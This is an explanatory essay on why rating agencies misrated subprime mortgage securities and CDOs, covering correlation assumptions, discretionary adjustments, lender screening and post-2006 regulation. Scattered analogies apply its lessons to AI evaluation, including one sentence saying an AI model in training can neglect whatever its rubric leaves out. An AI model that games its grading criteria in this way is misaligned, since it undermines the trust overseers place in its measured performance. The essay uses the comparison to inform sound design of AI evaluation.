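The account is more accurate for Moody's. Until late 2006, it estimated subprime losses from the characteristics of the whole pool, although the Commission's staff list about twenty of these, including loan size relative to house value, proof of income and the lender's record. Moody's had introduced a loan-by-loan simulation for better-quality mortgages in 2003, but it phased in the subprime version only when house prices were already falling. Averages mattered most when Moody's rated CDOs before their managers had bought all the assets. It treated each of these pools as a set of identical bonds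 with the average features that the manager had promised.

Scoring each loan separately prevents issuers from hiding risky loans behind a pool's average. It doesn't help if the loan data is false, or if the model has learned the wrong relation between a loan's features and its chance of default.

### Where S&P's loan data came from

S&P had no records of how individual loans had performed, although Raiter believed when he joined that rating agencies had enormous amounts of data. It built its 1996 model from data that its customers supplied on about 250,000 loans, and later bought data from vendors. S&P had therefore learned what a risky loan looks like from the parties it graded, and was likely to share their blind spots.

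The records were also short. MacKenzie notes that one widely used collection began in 1991, and that house prices kept rising even through the mild recession of the early 2000s, so many borrowers in trouble could sell their homes instead of defaulting. S&P's model included a house price index to capture falling prices, but Raiter says the firm also used it to adjust for increases, which would have made loans look safer during a boom. In 2003, Moody's introduced a simulation that ran each loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by an average of roughly 4 percent a year. If both agencies relied on data from the same good years, a second agency's AAA was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

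S&P's analysts found part of the problem. They introduced a version of the model based on about 650,000 loans in late 2002 or early 2003, and collected data on 2.8 million loans for the next one. By early 2004, their preliminary analysis suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some subprime loans and some "Alt-A" loans, the grade just above subprime. S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005. In three successive budgets, Raiter's group asked for money to develop the 2.8-million-loan version, and management refused each time without giving a reason. To his knowledge, S&P never implemented it.

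Raiter thinks the new version would have made deals with the worst loans unprofitable. He may be biased, since the firm had refused his requests, and a model built on more loans from the same boom might still have underestimated a national fall in prices. But his dates show that analysts had evidence of this fault more than three years before the mass downgrades, and the firm chose not to pay for the remedy.

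### The correlation of 0.3

S&P's CDO software, CDO Evaluator, appeared in November 2001. In models of this type, each debt has a hidden score, which represents the value of the borrower's assets:

hidden score = √ρ × common shock + √(1 − ρ) × individual luck

The common shock is the same for every debt in the pool, and both it and individual luck follow a standard normal distribution. A debt defaults if its score falls below a cutoff. Here ρ is the correlation between two hidden scores, not between the defaults themselves as in the two-bond example. In the simplest version, by the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek, the pool consists of very many identical debts. If each defaults with probability p, the chance that more than a share x of them default is:

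Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose that each BBB slice in a CDO has a 2 percent chance of default, that a defaulted slice pays nothing, and that the AAA slice starts to lose money when a quarter of the pool has defaulted. The AAA slice then has a 0.33 percent chance of loss when the correlation ρ is 0.3 and a 1.3 percent chance when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.8, its chance of loss is 2.5 percent, which is higher than the 2 percent chance for any single BBB slice in the pool.

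S&P set ρ at 0.3 for pairs of companies in the same industry. An interviewee told MacKenzie that S&P chose this value partly because it made the new software's results similar to those of its old rule, which lowered the ratings of debts from any industry that made up more than 8 percent of a pool. S&P then used 0.3 for pairs of mortgage securities too. It had tried to estimate the value for mortgage securities from data, but one interviewee said that defaults had been too rare to give a stable answer.

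Moody's reached almost the same number using a different method. It assumed a baseline correlation of 0.22 between two subprime securities and added 0.1 if both dated from the same year. It based the 0.22 on how often its own ratings of such securities had moved up or down together, so the baseline partly measured Moody's past behaviour in years when it had changed few of these ratings.

One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that CDOs made from BBB mortgage slices would not have been worth building if the assumed correlation had been 0.5 instead of 0.3. Fitch assumed about 0.55 for subprime securities, and its share of CDO ratings fell from around 65 percent before 2004 to around 15 percent in 2006 and 2007. This looks like arrangers shopping for the lowest correlation, though MacKenzie is more cautious because Fitch's software simulated one year at a time, which makes large clusters of defaults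 rarer. Fitch's 0.55 may therefore have been no stricter in practice than S&P's 0.3.

S&P's correlation assumptions looked prudent in 2001. Subprime securities made up only 30 to 40 percent of a typical CDO's pool at the time. S&P assumed a correlation of 0.1 between different kinds of lending, while its model for companies assumed zero between industries. An S&P researcher later found that losses on pools of American home loans from 1995 to 2002 had an average correlation of 0.06. But arrangers went on to fill their CDOs with subprime securities, so the 0.3 that S&P assumed within one kind of lending applied to most of the pool. As the Lucas critique would predict, an assumption that fitted the deals of 2001 became unsafe once arrangers designed deals around it.

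### Two groups and two layers

Inside each agency, one group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. To rate a CDO of mortgage securities, the CDO group used the mortgage group's existing ratings to set the default probabilities in its own model. It did not examine the home loans. If the mortgage group had underestimated losses, its BBB ratings were too high on many securities at once. The default probabilities in the CDO model were then too low, and because the model assumed a low correlation, it treated the resulting defaults as mostly unrelated.

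MacKenzie describes this as eating the free lunch of diversification twice, because both groups gave credit for it. The mortgage group's rules made this worse by penalising pools concentrated in one region. Lenders therefore spread their loans as widely as they could, which made the securities similar and exposed them all to a national fall in house prices.

The table uses MacKenzie's figures to compare the default rates that S&P's software assumed in 2006 with what happened to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

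| Original rating | Defaults assumed over three years | Defaults by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried a calculation that nobody had done because of how the work was divided. They modelled the home loans, worked out which BBB slices would fail together, and got a correlation of about 0.8. Rating these CDOs wasn't their job at the time and they knew their method was crude, so they never wrote it up.

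The agencies did look through both layers in a related product, the "CDO-squared", a CDO made from slices of other CDOs that held company debt. One group handled both layers, merging the underlying pools and running its model on the companies. Arrangers therefore had less to gain, and the market stayed small. MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division of labour mattered, not only the fees, since the agencies charged for rating both products. The comparison is imperfect because tracing thousands of home loans through every security in a CDO took far more computing than tracing company debts.

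Developers can also layer AI graders, for example by training one on another's verdicts. A check on the second grader that relies on those verdicts instead of the original answers would repeat the CDO groups' mistake.

### Fees, market share and staffing

The SEC (2008) spent ten months examining Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It found that none of them had comprehensive written procedures for rating residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). They did not always record why they had departed from their models, and their monitoring of existing ratings appeared weaker than their initial rating work. At two agencies, CDO staff did not appear to grow as fast as the number of deals, according to the Risk.net article *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*.

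Raiter reports that between 1995 and 2005, revenue in S&P's mortgage group grew tenfold and the number of ratings grew five- or sixfold, while staffing lagged well behind. The same analysts produced ratings and maintained the criteria, and the criteria suffered. S&P also declined to apply new versions of its model to securities it had already rated because, Raiter says, senior managers feared volatile ratings and lost revenue.

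An agency could earn up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a CDO, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The subcommittee's full report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, shows how closely managers watched their share of the business. Richard Michalek, a former senior analyst at Moody's, testified that a new department head had asked investment banks which analysts were difficult, named Michalek as one of them, and asked for reasons not to fire him. In 2004, S&P managers discussed adjusting their criteria for CDOs of real estate assets because of an "ongoing threat of losing deals".

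Published criteria did not remove this pressure. *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (Levin, 2011), a letter from the senator who chaired the subcommittee, quotes Moody's chief credit officer, who wrote in 2007 that the criteria limited what a rating committee could do but usually left "plenty of latitude within those boundaries to register market influence". Arrangers could therefore design deals to meet the published criteria and also press for a generous reading of them.

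Raiter says that market share was "not a problem" for S&P's mortgage group, which rated between 92 and 96 percent of deals. Investors usually expected at least two ratings, so Moody's and S&P could both rate nearly every deal. Such high shares could mean that neither agency had much to fear from the other, or that both had loosened their standards enough to keep every customer. Agencies did sometimes lose business. In 2003, a Moody's manager reported that the agency's share of ratings on commercial property loans had fallen from 84 to 75 percent, mainly because competitors had eased their standards.

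### The downgrades of 2007

On July 10, 2007, S&P announced that it might downgrade 612 subprime tranches, and Moody's downgraded 399 issued in 2006 and 52 issued in 2005. The next day Moody's put 184 CDO tranches under review, and on July 12 S&P downgraded 498 of the 612. Nearly all the tranches in this first wave were rated BBB or lower. House prices had by then fallen only about 4 percent from their peak.

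The market had moved nearly eight months before Moody's downgraded BBB subprime slices in large numbers. By late February 2007, an index that tracked the cost of insuring those slices had fallen from 100 to about 67. The agencies also kept issuing top grades. After July 10, Moody's rated another $119 billion of mortgage securities, 90 percent of it AAA, and $51 billion of CDOs, 88 percent of it AAA.

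Investors already distrusted the ratings before the July downgrades. In mid-June, Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of CDOs from two failing hedge funds and, as MacKenzie recounts, found that it could sell them for only about 20 percent of their face value. The downgrades did force some investors to sell and trigger demands for collateral, but the order of events casts doubt on the Senate subcommittee's view that they were the most immediate cause of the financial crisis.

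Levin reports that the agencies eventually cut more than 90 percent of the AAA ratings on subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk. A downgrade is a changed forecast, however, and actual losses were far more common among CDOs, whose ratings were built on the ratings of mortgage securities, than among the mortgage securities themselves. The Commission's staff followed securities that Moody's had rated in 2006. About 80 percent of the AAA slices of mortgage securities were downgraded, but just under 10 percent had failed to make promised payments of principal by the time of the staff's 2010 report. Among AAA slices of CDOs, more than 80 percent had failed to do so.

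### What emails and interviews cannot establish

Senate investigators chose the emails they published from hundreds of thousands of documents. The emails show that some analysts were worried and that managers discussed criteria and customers together. Few of them show what grade a particular security would have received without commercial pressure. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on company directors' liability, the SEC's examiners found no evidence that business considerations had affected the agencies' methods or models. The Senate subcommittee reached a harsher conclusion three years later, after finding messages that included one about delaying tougher criteria to "massage" the numbers and "preserve market share". Neither body could measure how much the pressure raised the ratings, because that requires a statistical comparison of many deals.

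Interviews have other weaknesses. MacKenzie found people through introductions from earlier interviewees, so they are not a representative sample. Most of those from the agencies were CDO specialists, who could say little about whether the mortgage groups had lowered their standards. People who took part in a disaster may also remember it in their own favour, which makes the interviews from before the crisis valuable. Those interviews contain little sign that anyone saw the danger in CDOs of mortgage securities, and the interviewees who worried about complex products had a different product in mind.

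The agencies' main defence was that they had warned investors. Moody's chief executive testified that the company had published warnings about riskier mortgages starting in July 2003 and had adjusted its assumptions. In September 2005 S&P published an article on the housing boom called "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?" The subcommittee replied that the agencies had ignored their own warnings and kept issuing inflated ratings. The agencies had also argued in court that ratings were only opinions, and judges had accepted this.

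MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it for the sake of fees. His best evidence that others shared their mistake is a trade at Morgan Stanley. One of the bank's trading groups expected subprime loans to fail and bought insurance on $2 billion of BBB mortgage slices. To cover the cost, it sold insurance on about $16 billion of AAA slices of CDOs built largely from the same kind of BBB slices. The bank lost $9 billion. The traders had treated the AAA slices as safe, even though they were right about the loans, had no rating fees to protect and had good reason to check.

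## What statistical studies of the ratings show

The failed ratings could have had at least three causes. Lenders and arrangers may have gamed the criteria they could see, making loans and securities that scored well on whatever the models measured. The agencies may have used their discretion to please clients, giving higher grades than their own models supported. Or nearly everyone may have relied on the same wrong assumptions, for example about house prices, in which case honest raters would have failed too.

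Each cause should show up differently in the data. Gaming makes loans default more often than older loans with the same recorded features. Discretion makes the final grade differ from the model's output. A shared wrong assumption damages every deal that depends on it, including deals that nobody gamed and no agency favoured.

### What lenders stopped checking

Rajan and colleagues begin with how much a lender chooses to find out about a borrower. "Hard" information is anything an outsider can verify, such as a credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan amount divided by the value of the house). "Soft" information is what a loan officer learns by asking around, for example that the applicant may soon lose their job or that the appraiser inflated the house's value. In their model, the lender gets hard information for free but has to pay for soft information. Investors who buy the loan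 see only the hard information and the interest rate, so they pay the same price whether or not the lender investigated.

Suppose that investigating an applicant costs $300 and prevents $1,000 of losses on average (the figures are invented). A lender that keeps all its loans gains $700 by investigating. A lender that sells 80 percent of them bears only a fifth of the losses, so investigating saves it $200, which is less than the $300 it costs. In this example, lenders stop investigating once they sell more than 70 percent of their loans. Lenders sold about 30 percent of subprime loans into securities in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006.

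Investors in the model expect lenders to stop investigating, so they pay less for the loans. But a statistical model fitted to older loans doesn't account for this change in lenders' behavior.

If lenders did stop using soft information, hard information should explain more of the interest rates they charged. Rajan and colleagues tested this on securitized subprime loans by regressing interest rates on credit score and loan-to-value ratio, separately for each year. The R², the share of the variation in rates that these two numbers account for, rose from 3 percent in 1997 to almost 50 percent in 2006. The range of rates charged to borrowers with the same credit score also narrowed. It narrowed about three times as fast for scores below 600, where soft information matters most, as for higher scores. More accurate credit scores could also have raised the R², but then predictions of default should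 have improved.

The ratings got worse. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model estimates the chance of default within two years from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and how fully the borrower had documented their finances. The researchers then applied it unchanged to later loans.

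| Year of loan | Predicted to default | Defaulted | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model estimated that loans made in 2004 were half as risky as those made in 2001. The average credit score did rise over that period, from 611 to 639, but part of the drop in estimated risk is probably an artefact, because interest rates fell across the whole economy and the model treats a low rate as a sign of a safe borrower. Falling rates can't explain the much larger errors for 2005 and 2006, because market rates were rising then.

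Falling house prices can't explain the errors for the earlier loans either. In August 2007, the national index fell below its level from two years earlier for the first time, too late to affect the two-year record of loans made up to 2004.

The errors were largest where soft information should matter most. Borrowers who document their income and assets provide, as hard information, much of what a loan officer would otherwise have to find out. For 2006 loans, a model refitted each year underpredicted defaults by 9.8 points among fully documented borrowers and by 20.1 points among the rest, although the two groups lived in largely the same areas. To check whether the method itself produced the errors, Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test that repeated the exercise within the years when lenders still kept most of their loans. For poorly documented loans made in 1999 and 2000, the model was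 off by about 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Refitting the model every year, so that predictions for 2006 drew on loans made up to 2005, cut the error for 2006 from 25.5 points to 15.1. In the hardest test, Rajan and colleagues then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. This cut the error to 6.1 points for 2006 loans and from 8.3 to 4.9 for 2005 loans, so roughly half of the refitted model's error remained.

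These steps roughly break down the 33.2 percent default rate on 2006 loans. The old model predicted 7.7 percentage points, falling house prices account for about 9, and 6.1 remain unexplained. The other 10 points were explained once the model was fitted to more recent loans. Some of those 10 also reflect lenders' behaviour, because lenders had already changed how they chose borrowers by the time they made those loans. These causes can't be fully separated, since a fall in house prices does the most damage to borrowers whom nobody checked.

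A more general weakness is that the study uses the share of loans sold across the whole market, not by each lender, so anything else that changed steadily over the decade could have contributed. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the Lucas critique. In the published abstract (2015), Rajan and colleagues write that lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on reported characteristics even if unreported ones were worse. That is closer to gaming, though nobody had to falsify anything. An AI model in training can likewise neglect whatever its rubric leaves out without any attempt to deceive.

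The agencies don't seem to have compensated for this problem. If they had seen it, they would have required thicker cushions beneath the AAA slices of the pools where a model for predicting defaults was most wrong. In pools from 2005 and 2006, Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the thickness of the cushions and how wrong the model was.

### The jump at a credit score of 620

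*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), by Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, doesn't depend on a trend over time. It compares borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. Guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had made 620 a conventional minimum, so lenders could more easily sell loans made to borrowers just above it. These borrowers were otherwise nearly identical to those just below 620 and should have been very slightly safer. Yet among poorly documented loans, those just above 620 defaulted around 10 to 25 percent more often. Keys and his co-authors infer that lenders screened applicants below 620 more carefully because they might have to keep those loans.

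Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014), accept that defaults jump at 620 but dispute the reason. They argue that the guidelines led lenders to examine applicants below 620 more carefully, whether or not they meant to sell the loan. As evidence, they cite loans for which defaults jump at the cutoff but the share sold does not. If they are right, the jump is evidence that a widely known threshold changed how closely lenders examined applicants, but not that selling loans made lenders careless. The results on interest rates and prediction errors would stand, because they don't rely on the cutoff, but they would have less support from other evidence.

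### AAA slices larger than the model supported

To measure discretion, a researcher needs both the model's output and the final rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses both for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The data came from one large agency, which a later paper identifies as S&P.

For each CDO, the agency's model estimates a level of loss that the pool is very unlikely to exceed. If that level is 35 percent, the model supports an AAA slice of up to 65 percent of the deal. Griffin and Tang first checked that the model was not unusual by building a simple simulation that used only the averages for each pool. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's.

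In the final ratings, the agency gave AAA to 75.5 percent of the average CDO, although only 63.4 percent qualified under the model. Griffin and Tang call the difference between the two shares an "adjustment". The average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points, and 84 percent of adjustments were upward. The correlation between the two shares was only 0.49.

The agency raised the AAA share furthest above the model's figure for the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA share, that share averaged 42.6 percent, but the agency granted 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, the average adjustment was about zero. AAA slices therefore ended up similar in size even though the pools beneath them differed a great deal.

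The agencies said that their committees also considered the manager's experience, insurance, emergency sources of cash and how far a deal's assets exceeded its debts, which could justify departing from the model. But the model's own result explained about half of the variation in adjustments, and adding the first three factors explained less than 1 percent more. Deals with more assets relative to their debts got smaller adjustments, the opposite of what the agencies' account implies.

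A better defence is that the model covers only losses on the pool. It ignores the interest that the pool earns, which can absorb some of those losses, and the agency analysed those cash flows separately. Griffin and Tang had the results of that analysis for 408 CDOs, and the deals that looked strongest in it received smaller adjustments, not larger ones. So cash flows don't explain which deals the agency helped, though they may still justify part of the 12.1 points.

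Griffin and Tang then followed the ratings until July 2009. A larger AAA slice has a thinner cushion beneath it, so other things being equal it is more likely to be downgraded. If the committees had been responding to real strengths that the model missed, those strengths should have offset the thinner cushion. But when the adjustment made an AAA slice 10 points larger, the odds of a more severe downgrade were 21 to 38 percent higher, depending on which other factors the estimate allows for. However, downgrades are the agency's own later opinions, so some may reflect the agency abandoning its adjustments rather than new losses.

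The agency also departed from its published standard for AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of AAA slices met only its default-rate standard for AA. From about that month, new CDOs met the AAA standard, but the agency kept applying the looser one to older deals. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The looser standard had only a small effect, making the average AAA slice about 2.7 points larger.

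The averages of 12.1 points and 84 percent come from the 2009 draft. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), covers the same 916 CDOs and again finds that larger adjustments preceded worse downgrades. After correcting for both the adjustments and the looser standard, it concludes that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

These results count against the idea that visible criteria alone ruined the ratings. The agency used its judgement to raise the grades above the model's output, and the extra AAA debt performed badly. If arrangers had succeeded only by gaming the model, the inflation would have been in the model's output and the final grades would have matched it. An arranger who could get 69 percent AAA for a pool when the model's figure was 43 percent had less need to game anything. S&P's CDO ratings would have been better if it had kept to its published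 method, but this shows only that the model was better than the judgement applied on top of it. Griffin and Tang took the model's inputs as given, and a model with the wrong inputs can still rank deals better than a committee does while setting every cushion too thin.

### Why a second AAA rating added little

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, considered two explanations for the adjustments. Issuers may have shopped for the most lenient agency, or the agencies may have loosened their standards to be picked, which the paper calls "rating catering". If issuers were only shopping, the issuer of a CDO with a single AAA rating had probably tried for a second and failed, so that CDO should turn out worse than one with two. Benmelech and Dlugosz had found some evidence of this. Slices rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded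 by January 2008.

Investors seem to have trusted AAA ratings more when they came from both Moody's and S&P. Across 2,790 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues found that AAA slices rated by only one of the two carried interest rates about 0.05 percentage points higher than those rated by both. Even a saving of 0.04 points was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer of an average deal, while a second rating cost about $500,000.

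Yet CDOs with one rating had roughly a third of the odds of an "event of default", a breach of conditions written into the CDO's contract, compared with CDOs that had both ratings. This measure is more objective than a downgrade because the agencies don't decide it. Griffin and colleagues followed ratings until June 2010, well after Benmelech and Dlugosz stopped. They also examined slices of the CDOs themselves, whereas they say the earlier study covered the securities inside CDOs. But only 11 percent of deals had a single rating, and those deals may have been unusual. Issuers may have sought two ratings for their weaker deals in particular, or sold the weaker deals to less careful buyers.

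Griffin and colleagues had the inputs that both agencies used for 716 CDOs. For the same pool, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57 percent. When both sets of inputs were run through a single model, the share of the deal that could be AAA differed by an average of 6 percentage points. But the final ratings hardly differed. In the wider sample, among slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3 percent by value were rated AAA by both.

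The adjustments narrowed the gap between the two agencies. When Moody's model supported 10 points more AAA than S&P's did, S&P adjusted its rating upward by about 7 points. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5 points. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what the other would accept.

Both agencies' adjustments predicted later downgrades. If S&P's analysts had instead been using information from outside their model that happened to agree with Moody's, their adjustments should have improved the ratings. Where S&P had originally judged a pool riskier than Moody's did, it also later downgraded the deal more severely than Moody's did, as if returning to its first opinion.

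Simple catering doesn't explain why S&P's AAA slices also moved towards Moody's figure when Moody's model was the stricter of the two, since S&P was then under no pressure to be more lenient. The final AAA share was on average 6.5 points away from what Moody's model supported and 8.4 points away from what S&P's supported. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers usually sized their slices to fit Moody's model. If so, gaming and discretion both shaped the same deals, with the arranger building the deal around one agency's criteria and the other agency using its discretion to match.

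The two agencies' models gave results different enough to be a useful warning, but an investor who saw only the two AAA ratings would have thought the agencies had reached the same view independently. A comparison of two AI graders should therefore use the scores each gives before anyone has tuned or overridden one grader to match the other.

### AAA mortgage securities that mostly paid

*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) questions whether the mortgage ratings were so bad. Ospina and Uhlig assembled data on home-loan securities issued up to 2008 without backing from the government-sponsored companies, and added up what each had paid by the end of 2013. Most of the securities had been rated AAA, and these lost 2.3 percent on average. The AAA slices of subprime deals did particularly well. A small share of the securities accounted for most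 of the losses. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was modest, which challenges the view that bad mortgage ratings were a major factor in the crisis.

The finding covers mortgage securities but not the CDOs built from them. Loan losses of 8 percent could wipe out the AAA slices of CDOs built on BBB mortgage slices while causing no losses on the AAA mortgage slices.

Whether 2.3 percent is a small loss depends on what AAA was supposed to mean. Griffin and Tang give Fitch's standard for an AAA slice of a CDO as a 0.08 percent chance of default over seven years, and 2.3 percent is nearly 30 times that. But a rating is a forecast across many possible futures, and what happened was one of the worst. If AAA mortgage slices lose 2.3 percent in a crash of this kind and nothing otherwise, their expected loss is 0.08 percent when the chance of such a crash is about 1 in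 29. Someone who thought in 2005 that a national housing crash was that unlikely could have defended the rating.

Nobody could defend the CDO ratings in this way. Write-downs eventually took about 66 percent of the CDOs' value. In Griffin and Tang's sample, CDOs made from asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage securities, had 79.8 percent of their value in AAA slices. After losses wiped out the 20.2 percent beneath them, the AAA slices would have lost about 57 percent of their value. For the AAA slices to have an expected loss of 0.08 percent, the chance of the crash would have to be about 1 in 700.

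### How much each cause explains

The same figures show that S&P would hardly have helped investors in CDOs of asset-backed securities by following its model to the letter. Its adjustments raised the AAA share of these deals by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Without them, AAA slices would have made up 71.7 percent of the average deal, and the same write-downs would have cost their holders 52 percent instead of 57. Without the looser AAA standard as well, the loss would have been about 50 percent.

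A comparison across types of CDO supports the same conclusion. CDOs of company loans received adjustments of 16.0 points, about twice as large as those for CDOs of asset-backed securities. Yet by July 2009 only 30 percent of the AAA slices of company-loan CDOs had been downgraded, compared with 78.6 percent for CDOs of asset-backed securities. Within a given type, a larger adjustment meant a worse outcome, but what the CDO held mattered far more. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard College thesis on 735 CDOs of asset-backed securities, likewise attributes their poor performance mainly to low-quality housing assets from 2006 and 2007, although it also finds that the choice of underwriter mattered.

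The remaining explanation is the inputs, and the simple CDO model from the previous section shows which ones caused the ratings to fail. In that model, a large pool of BBB slices backs a AAA slice, which loses money if more than a quarter of the pool defaults.

| Each BBB slice's chance of default | AAA slice's chance of loss if ρ = 0.3 | AAA slice's chance of loss if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.33% | 2.5% |
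| 10% | 9.5% | 14% |

Correcting only the correlation makes the AAA slice about 8 times as risky, while raising only the chance of default to 10 percent makes it about 29 times as risky. The 10 percent is an invented figure, but the AAA slice is unsafe at either correlation once the BBB slices are much weaker than their rating implies.

Gaming and shared assumptions both made the BBB slices weaker than their ratings implied. In the breakdown of defaults on 2006 loans, falling house prices account for about 9 points, which a shared belief in stable prices would hide. Lenders' behaviour accounts for 6 to 16 points, depending on how much of the improvement from newer data one credits to it. For the loans themselves, gaming may therefore have done as much harm as the mistake about house prices, or more. Shared assumptions mattered relatively more for the CDOs, because correlation was also underestimated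 and a national fall in prices hits every pool at once, whereas careless lending raises defaults even when prices are rising.

For the CDOs at the centre of the crisis, shared wrong assumptions were probably the largest cause, followed closely by gaming. Discretion, at least in the form of adjustments to the model's output, contributed least, although the rating data show it most directly. This order is a judgement, because no study has measured all three causes on the same deals. The order could understate discretion, because an agency can also please its clients through the model's inputs. For example, S&P's refusal to pay for a better loan model would not appear as an adjustment in Griffin and Tang's data.

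The causes can't be fully separated, because arrangers can game a rating model only by exploiting an error in it. If MacKenzie's interviewee was right about the effect of assuming a correlation of 0.5, correcting that one input would have left few CDOs of BBB slices for arrangers to tune or for S&P to rate generously.

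## What happened when the rules for rating agencies changed

Legislators and regulators in the United States and the European Union rewrote the rules for rating agencies several times after 2006. They based each change on a belief about why ratings go wrong, so the results test that belief. The tests are rough because the main American law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, changed several things at once while the economy was recovering from the financial crisis.

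| Change | Belief behind it |
|---|---|
| US, 2006: any qualified agency can register | Too few agencies competed |
| US, from 2007: agencies publish methods and track records | Outsiders couldn't check the ratings |
| US, 2010: arrangers share deal data with agencies they didn't hire | Only the hired agency saw the evidence |
| US, 2010: investors and the SEC can punish errors more easily | Wrong ratings cost the agencies too little |
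| US, from 2010: federal rules stop referring to ratings | Regulation made investors depend on ratings |
| US, proposed in 2010: an independent body assigns the rater | Issuers chose their own raters |
| EU, 2013: some issuers must change raters and hire two | Agencies and issuers grew too close |

### More agencies to choose from

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 let agencies register with the SEC, which had previously decided informally whose ratings counted. Its supporters expected new agencies to improve ratings. Sibthorpe's *Finishing What Congress Started* puts S&P and Moody's combined share of the global market at roughly 80 percent at the time. At the end of 2024, S&P rated 94.3 percent and Moody's 98.6 percent of 5,588 American investment-grade corporate bonds. Sibthorpe, who works for a smaller agency, Morningstar DBRS, concludes that competition has worsened. But the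 2006 and 2024 figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a market share and the others are the percentages of bonds each agency rated, and several agencies can rate the same bond.

New agencies gained market share in structured finance. Sibthorpe says arrangers there can switch agencies between deals at almost no cost. Corporate borrowers have less choice because many investors' mandates and bond indices recognise only the old agencies. Competition therefore grew where issuers can most easily shop for ratings.

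Becker and Milbourn (2011) ran the best-known test of whether competition improves ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang summarise the results in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*. Between 1995 and 2006, in industries where Fitch won more business, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings and the quality of their ratings fell. The suggested reason is that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, so the agency has less incentive to protect it.

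Fitch's share in an industry was unrelated to the industry's profitability, its credit growth or how hard its defaults were to predict. Some feature of the industry is therefore less likely to explain both Fitch's success and the higher ratings, though Fitch's share was not assigned at random. The study covers the years before registration under the 2006 Act began, so it tests the belief behind the Act more than the Act itself. Dimitrov and colleagues found that after 2006, Moody's and S&P kept giving higher ratings in industries where Fitch was strong, while Fitch's average share rose from 37 percent to 53 percent in 2012.

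To get more competitors, the SEC also had to let some new agencies depend on individual clients more than it normally considered safe. Under a 2007 SEC rule, an agency may not issue a rating for a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. A new agency with few customers can easily reach that limit. The SEC (2026) recounts that it exempted two such agencies, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) in 2011 and Morningstar Credit Ratings in 2012, and extended each exemption twice. Both were building a business in commercial mortgage securities, where a few arrangers brought most of the deals.

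### Making agencies pay for mistakes

Dodd-Frank weakened the agencies' defence that ratings are only opinions. An investor who sues now has to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to carry out a reasonable investigation. The SEC also gained the power to withdraw an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings in that class are inaccurate. Another provision made agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the registration documents of new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those securities.

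In practice, these penalties apply only to ratings that are too high, because investors sue when a highly rated bond defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating on a bond that pays. Suppose a missed default costs an agency M and a false warning costs it F. If the agency minimizes its expected cost, it will rate a bond as junk whenever the chance of default is above F/(F + M). When M is 19 times F, the cutoff is 5 percent. If new liability raises M to 39 times F, the cutoff falls to 2.5 percent, and every bond between the two cutoffs is now rated junk although nothing about the borrower has changed.

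Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether this happened to American corporate bond ratings. They compared 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 to July 2010 with 8,019 from then until May 2012. Ratings should have become more accurate if liability made agencies more careful, but lower and less informative if it only made them defensive.

The average rating rose after Dodd-Frank, from about BB+ to BBB−, but companies had also become healthier, with less debt and steadier share prices. After adjusting for such differences, Dimitrov and colleagues found that the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high as before the Act. The odds of a "false warning", a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

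Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that they learned less from them:

| Average price change after a downgrade | Before Dodd-Frank | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | −1.02% | −0.65% |
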